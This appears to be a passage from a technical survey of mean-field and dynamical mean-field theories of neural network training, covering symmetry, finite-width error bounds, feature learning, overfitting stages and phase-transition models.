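Mei and colleagues prove that a version of stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise converges to a near-optimal loss. The training time needed does not depend on m but, judging by their proof, can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron. They note that one can construct examples where the time is constant and others where it is exponential. The theorem guarantees the result only for a width exponential in the training time, so in the worst case the bound on the width is doubly exponential in the number of weights per neuron.

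Mei and colleagues' results for specific problems are more informative. In one problem, the inputs in both classes are Gaussian with mean zero and differ only in variance, so only the length of x distinguishes the classes. They analyse activations that rise from one constant level to another, when d is large and the number of neurons is at least a constant times d. They prove that one-pass training then comes close to the lowest possible loss with a number of examples that is proportional to d and doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

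### Symmetry within a single run

In the problem with two variances, rotating the inputs leaves the problem unchanged. If the starting density is also unchanged by rotations, it stays that way during training, so we only need to track the distribution of the weight vectors' lengths. In a simulation with 800 neurons and 40 inputs, this one-dimensional density replaced 32,000 weights and closely matched the measured histograms.

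Hajjar and Chizat (2023), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, prove the general rule that if a rotation or reflection T leaves the data, the target and the starting distribution of neurons unchanged, the population stays symmetric under T during training. Since (Tw)·x = w·(T⁻¹x), a neuron at Tw responds to x as a neuron at w responds to T⁻¹x, so T maps the path of the second neuron onto the path of the first. Rotational symmetry holds within each run when the network has infinitely many neurons, but in a finite network it holds only for the probability distribution over possible runs.

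Symmetry can restrict what the network learns. Suppose the target is odd, meaning that it changes sign when x does, and the starting output weights are symmetric around zero. The output of a ReLU network without biases then stays odd, and therefore linear in x, throughout training. Hajjar and Chizat prove that under the squared loss the network converges exponentially fast to the best linear fit, even though its hidden neurons move. Their result is an infinite-width counterpart of the one by Zhang and colleagues on networks without biases.

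Symmetry can also make the problem smaller. If the target depends only on the projection of x onto a subspace, rotations that leave this subspace fixed do not change the target, and Hajjar and Chizat use this to reduce the equation for the density to one with the same dimension as the subspace. When the target is the length of the projection, one dimension is enough. Even then, they could not prove that the neurons turn towards the subspace, although their simulations suggest this happens.

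For a target with one relevant direction w*, each neuron needs only two numbers, its output weight a and its overlap s with w*. In high dimensions, the parts of two weight vectors perpendicular to w* are nearly uncorrelated, so the overlap between neurons with overlaps s and s₁ is about s·s₁. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) gives the resulting equation,

ds/dt = a(1 − s²)(V'(s) − ∫ a₁s₁U'(s s₁) dρ(a₁, s₁)).

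V(s) is now the correlation between the target and a neuron with overlap s, and U(r) is the average product of two neurons' activations when their overlap is r.

As with a single neuron, letting d go to infinity first makes every overlap zero. If the information exponent is 2 or more, all the overlaps then stay at zero. In a real network, learning starts from the small random spread of the overlaps.

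Even with this spread, some averages don't show that the network is learning. For the target z², a reflection that reverses w* changes nothing, so the average overlap is zero throughout training. The average of s² can still grow, as half the neurons turn towards w* and the other half towards −w*.

### How long a finite network follows the limit

A finite network starts with a random sample of neurons, so its field differs slightly from that of the infinite population. Mei and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the resulting difference in loss up to time T is at most about Ce^(CT)√(D/m), where m is the number of neurons, D is the number of weights per neuron and C is a constant. The bound is small over short times if m is much larger than D, but it grows exponentially with T. They don't expect to improve this exponential dependence in general, because their theorem also covers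 unstable dynamics.

Early feature learning can take a long time. In the growth equation with p = 4 and c = 1, an overlap that starts at 0.1, a typical value for d = 100, reaches order one at about t = 50. If the bound on the squared error is e^T/m, keeping that bound small up to t = 50 requires more than 10²¹ neurons.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, show that this is far too pessimistic for some single-index targets. They compare each neuron with a copy that starts at the same point but moves as it would in an infinitely wide network. How the gap between the two grows or shrinks depends on how the neuron's velocity changes with its position, and on the gaps for all the other neurons. For these targets, a neuron's velocity is highly sensitive to its position only when the neuron is moving fast.

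The growth equation shows why this helps. If ds/dt = s^(p−1), a small error Δ obeys dΔ/dt = (p − 1)s^(p−2)Δ, so Δ grows in proportion to s^(p−1). In the example above, s grows tenfold and the error a thousandfold, so keeping the squared error small takes about a million neurons instead of 10²¹. The error hardly grows during the long wait near the starting value, because s barely changes.

Glasgow and colleagues prove that, for information exponents of 4 or more, a network whose numbers of neurons and training examples are polynomial in d can follow the limit until it has learned the target. The theorem requires weight vectors of length 1, fixed and equal output weights, and a student with the same activation function as the target. It also requires stability and symmetry conditions, though they don't believe all of these last conditions are necessary.

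### One neuron driven by noise and its own past

In the equation for ρ, each neuron's velocity depends only on the present state of the population. The present state is not enough when the same random quantities influence training repeatedly. This happens in deep networks, where signals pass forwards through a random starting matrix and errors pass back through its transpose. It also happens with a fixed training set, where the weights respond repeatedly to the same examples. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered materials, covers both cases.

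Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, explain the method with a system of N variables,

dh/dt = −(1/√N) A h,

where A is a symmetric matrix of random numbers with variance 1. Add one more variable, h₀, with its own random couplings to the others. Its equation contains a sum of N small terms, which splits into two parts.

The first part is what the other variables would contribute if they had evolved without h₀. Their values are then independent of the new couplings, so for large N their summed contribution behaves like Gaussian noise u(t). The covariance between u(t) and u(t') is C(t, t'), the average of h_i(t)h_i(t') over the other variables.

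The second part is feedback. In the past, h₀ pushed every other variable by an amount of order 1/√N, and each of these changes returns to h₀ through the same coupling. A returned term has size 1/N and contains the square of the coupling, which is never negative, so the N terms add up to order one instead of cancelling. The result is

dh₀/dt = u(t) + ∫ R(t, t') h₀(t') dt',

where the integral runs over earlier times and R(t, t') is the average effect on a variable at time t of a small push to that same variable at time t'. This integral is the memory. Without it, a push of size 1 would keep its size, but with it the push has grown to 4.9 after two units of time.

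Every variable is statistically like h₀, so C and R must also be averages over the solutions of this one equation. The task is therefore to find functions C and R that, when put into the equation, give solutions whose averages are the same C and R. This replaces N coupled variables with one random process, but C and R are functions of two times.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, apply this approach to deep networks as the width goes to infinity, with the training time and number of examples fixed. For a neuron in a hidden layer, the input to its activation function on example μ is

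h_μ(t) = u_μ(t) + γ₀ ∫ Σ_α [A_μα(t, s) + r_α(s) Φ_μα(t, s)] z_α(s) σ'(h_α(s)) ds,

with the integral from 0 to t and the sum over training examples. Here u is Gaussian noise from the random starting weights, r is the residual, and z is the error signal that reaches the neuron from the layer above. Φ compares the activity of the layer below on two examples at two times, and A is a response function like R. The constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. At γ₀ = 0 the memory disappears and only the kernel limit is left.

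In a linear network σ' is 1, so h is a linear function of Gaussian noise. It is therefore Gaussian, and matrix algebra gives the averages. With a nonlinear activation, σ'(h) multiplies the error signal inside the integral, so h is no longer Gaussian and its averages usually have no formula. Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the averages, use them to simulate many random neuron histories, compute new averages from those histories, and repeat until the values settle. Each average depends on two examples and two times, so with 100 examples and 100 time points it is a table of 100 million numbers.

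The solution predicts the loss curve and how the features in each layer change, without depending on the particular random initial weights. It stayed accurate where simpler approximations, including the fixed-kernel one, failed. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR images, the loss curves and kernels were nearly the same at different widths when γ₀ was held fixed, as the theory implies.

### Feature learning first, overfitting later

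Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used dynamical mean-field theory to study a two-layer network that trains on the same n noisy examples throughout. The network has m neurons with weight vectors of length 1, and the output weights all start at the same value a₀. The target depends on one direction of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. They first let n and d grow together and then let m grow, keeping α = n/(md) fixed.

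To make the equations manageable, the theory replaces the network's error on each example, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Because the symmetric start makes the neurons statistically identical, the theory needs only one output weight a(t), one overlap v(t) with the target direction, and correlation and response functions for a single neuron and for a pair. For general starting weights, it would need on the order of m² functions.

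If a₀ does not grow with m, training goes through these stages:

| Time | Output weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Falls together with the test error | Falls |
| Between 1 and m | Grow, but stay well below √m | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
| Order m and later | Reach order √m | Goes to zero | Rises |

In the first stage, the memory terms drop out and two equations remain:

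dv/dt = αa(1 − v²)(V'(v) − a v U'(v²)), da/dt = α(V(v) − aU(v²)).

Apart from the factor α, the first equation is the earlier equation for s with every neuron at the same point. If the target is a single neuron with the same activation as the student, and that activation has a linear part, then a and v both approach 1 and only the error from label noise remains.

To fit the noise too, the network needs large output weights. By a theorem of Bartlett, its ability to correlate with random labels is at most about a√(d/n), which equals a/√(αm). For labels with noise of standard deviation τ, a must therefore be of order τ√(αm). The output weights approach this size slowly, so at any moment the rest of the network behaves almost as if a were constant.

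As a approaches √m, the overlap v falls to about 1/√m, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. With such large output weights, neurons that still pointed along the target direction would make the output far too large, so the product av must stay of order one. The test error ends up at the level of a kernel method with fixed features. In one of their examples, with τ = 0.3 and α = 0.3, label noise alone gives a test error of 0.045. Their large-network formula gives a final test error between 0.13 and 0.15, about three times as high.

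Starting with output weights of order √m skips most of the useful stage. The network quickly finds the best linear fit. The hidden weights then move a long way, but perpendicular to the target direction, and the training error falls while the test error stays constant. Large movement of the hidden weights is therefore not evidence of feature learning, if feature learning means change that helps the task.

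The theory agrees well with simulations of ordinary two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, even though its equations describe gradient flow and use the Gaussian approximation. Less has been proved rigorously. Montanari and Urbani prove that the gap between training and test error is at most of order (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m, where a₁ is a constant. This rules out substantial overfitting before a time of order m^(1/4), whereas the theory predicts it at a time of order m. For m = 10,000, these times are 10 and 10,000, ignoring constants. They also prove that the two equations for a and v hold up to a time of order (ln m)^(1/3). They could not determine from their numerical solutions exactly how the duration of the last stage depends on m.

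The prediction that larger networks overfit later assumes that α is fixed, so the dataset grows with the network. The target must also have a linear part, because v starts at exactly zero and would otherwise stay there. The theory therefore doesn't cover the waiting times of targets with higher information exponents.

### Feature learning as a phase transition

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) avoids functions of two times by describing only the end of training. The network is trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. After a long time, its weights fluctuate according to a fixed probability distribution that favours small weights and a low training error. For each neuron, Göring and colleagues replace the influence of all the others with their average output, so that each neuron becomes an independent draw from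 one distribution. The average output of those draws must equal the average assumed at the outset.

With few examples or strong noise, the only stable solution has no alignment with the target. Beyond a critical dataset size, or below a critical noise level, this solution becomes unstable and the weights abruptly favour the relevant inputs. A kernel method improves smoothly in the same setting.

The simple theory roughly predicts where the transition occurs, but it greatly underestimates how much the test error improves afterwards. Göring and colleagues attribute the extra improvement to self-reinforcing selection, a competition like the one between the filters of Cao and colleagues. Neurons that start out better aligned increase their lead, and weight decay dominates the rest as the residual shrinks. On a parity of four out of 35 inputs, only 9 of 512 ReLU neurons became strongly correlated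 with the target. A theory in which every neuron is subject to the same average field suppresses this competition.

Göring and colleagues restore the effect without the interactions by giving each input coordinate its own typical weight size, which the theory adjusts to the data. If the weights on a relevant input grow, the penalty on them falls, so they can grow further. With this change, the theory closely matches the test error of trained networks across dataset sizes and noise levels. With unlimited data, the critical value of the squared noise strength for a parity of k inputs scales as 1/√k instead of 1/√(dk), so irrelevant inputs no longer make learning harder. The proof assumes that a slight preference for the relevant inputs already exists.

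The good fit is indirect evidence for the mechanism, because real networks have no adjustable penalty for each input. The modification suits targets that depend on a few individual inputs, a limitation that Göring and colleagues acknowledge. The theory also has no time variable. A computer solves its equations by repeated substitution, and these repetitions do not correspond to training steps. The transition happens as the dataset grows or the noise falls, so the theory does not predict when feature learning begins during a training run.

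### Equations that only a computer can solve

Most of the equations in this section have no closed-form solution. Göring and colleagues argue that the elaborate mathematics of such theories can obscure the mechanism even when the theories are accurate. A defender could reply that a numerical solution is still a prediction, and that it applies to every large network of a given type rather than to one random run.

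Such an equation explains only as much as an analyst can learn from it without solving it again for every case. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons, each with 320 inputs, from two sets of random weights that differed only in scale. With an activation that first falls and then rises, one run reached a low loss and the other got stuck at a high one. The equation for the distribution of the weight vectors' lengths reproduced both outcomes. It has to be solved numerically, but solving it shows that the starting lengths caused the difference, and it replaces 256,000 weights with a single curve.

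Montanari and Urbani also relied on numerical solutions, but then analysed how their equations behave as m grows. They found that overfitting starts at a time proportional to m, a result others can use and test without solving the equations.

The sampled solutions for deep nonlinear networks explain less. They simplify the problem substantially by showing that a few types of average are enough to determine training. However, each new dataset requires a new calculation, and a table of 100 million numbers may be no easier to interpret than the network itself.
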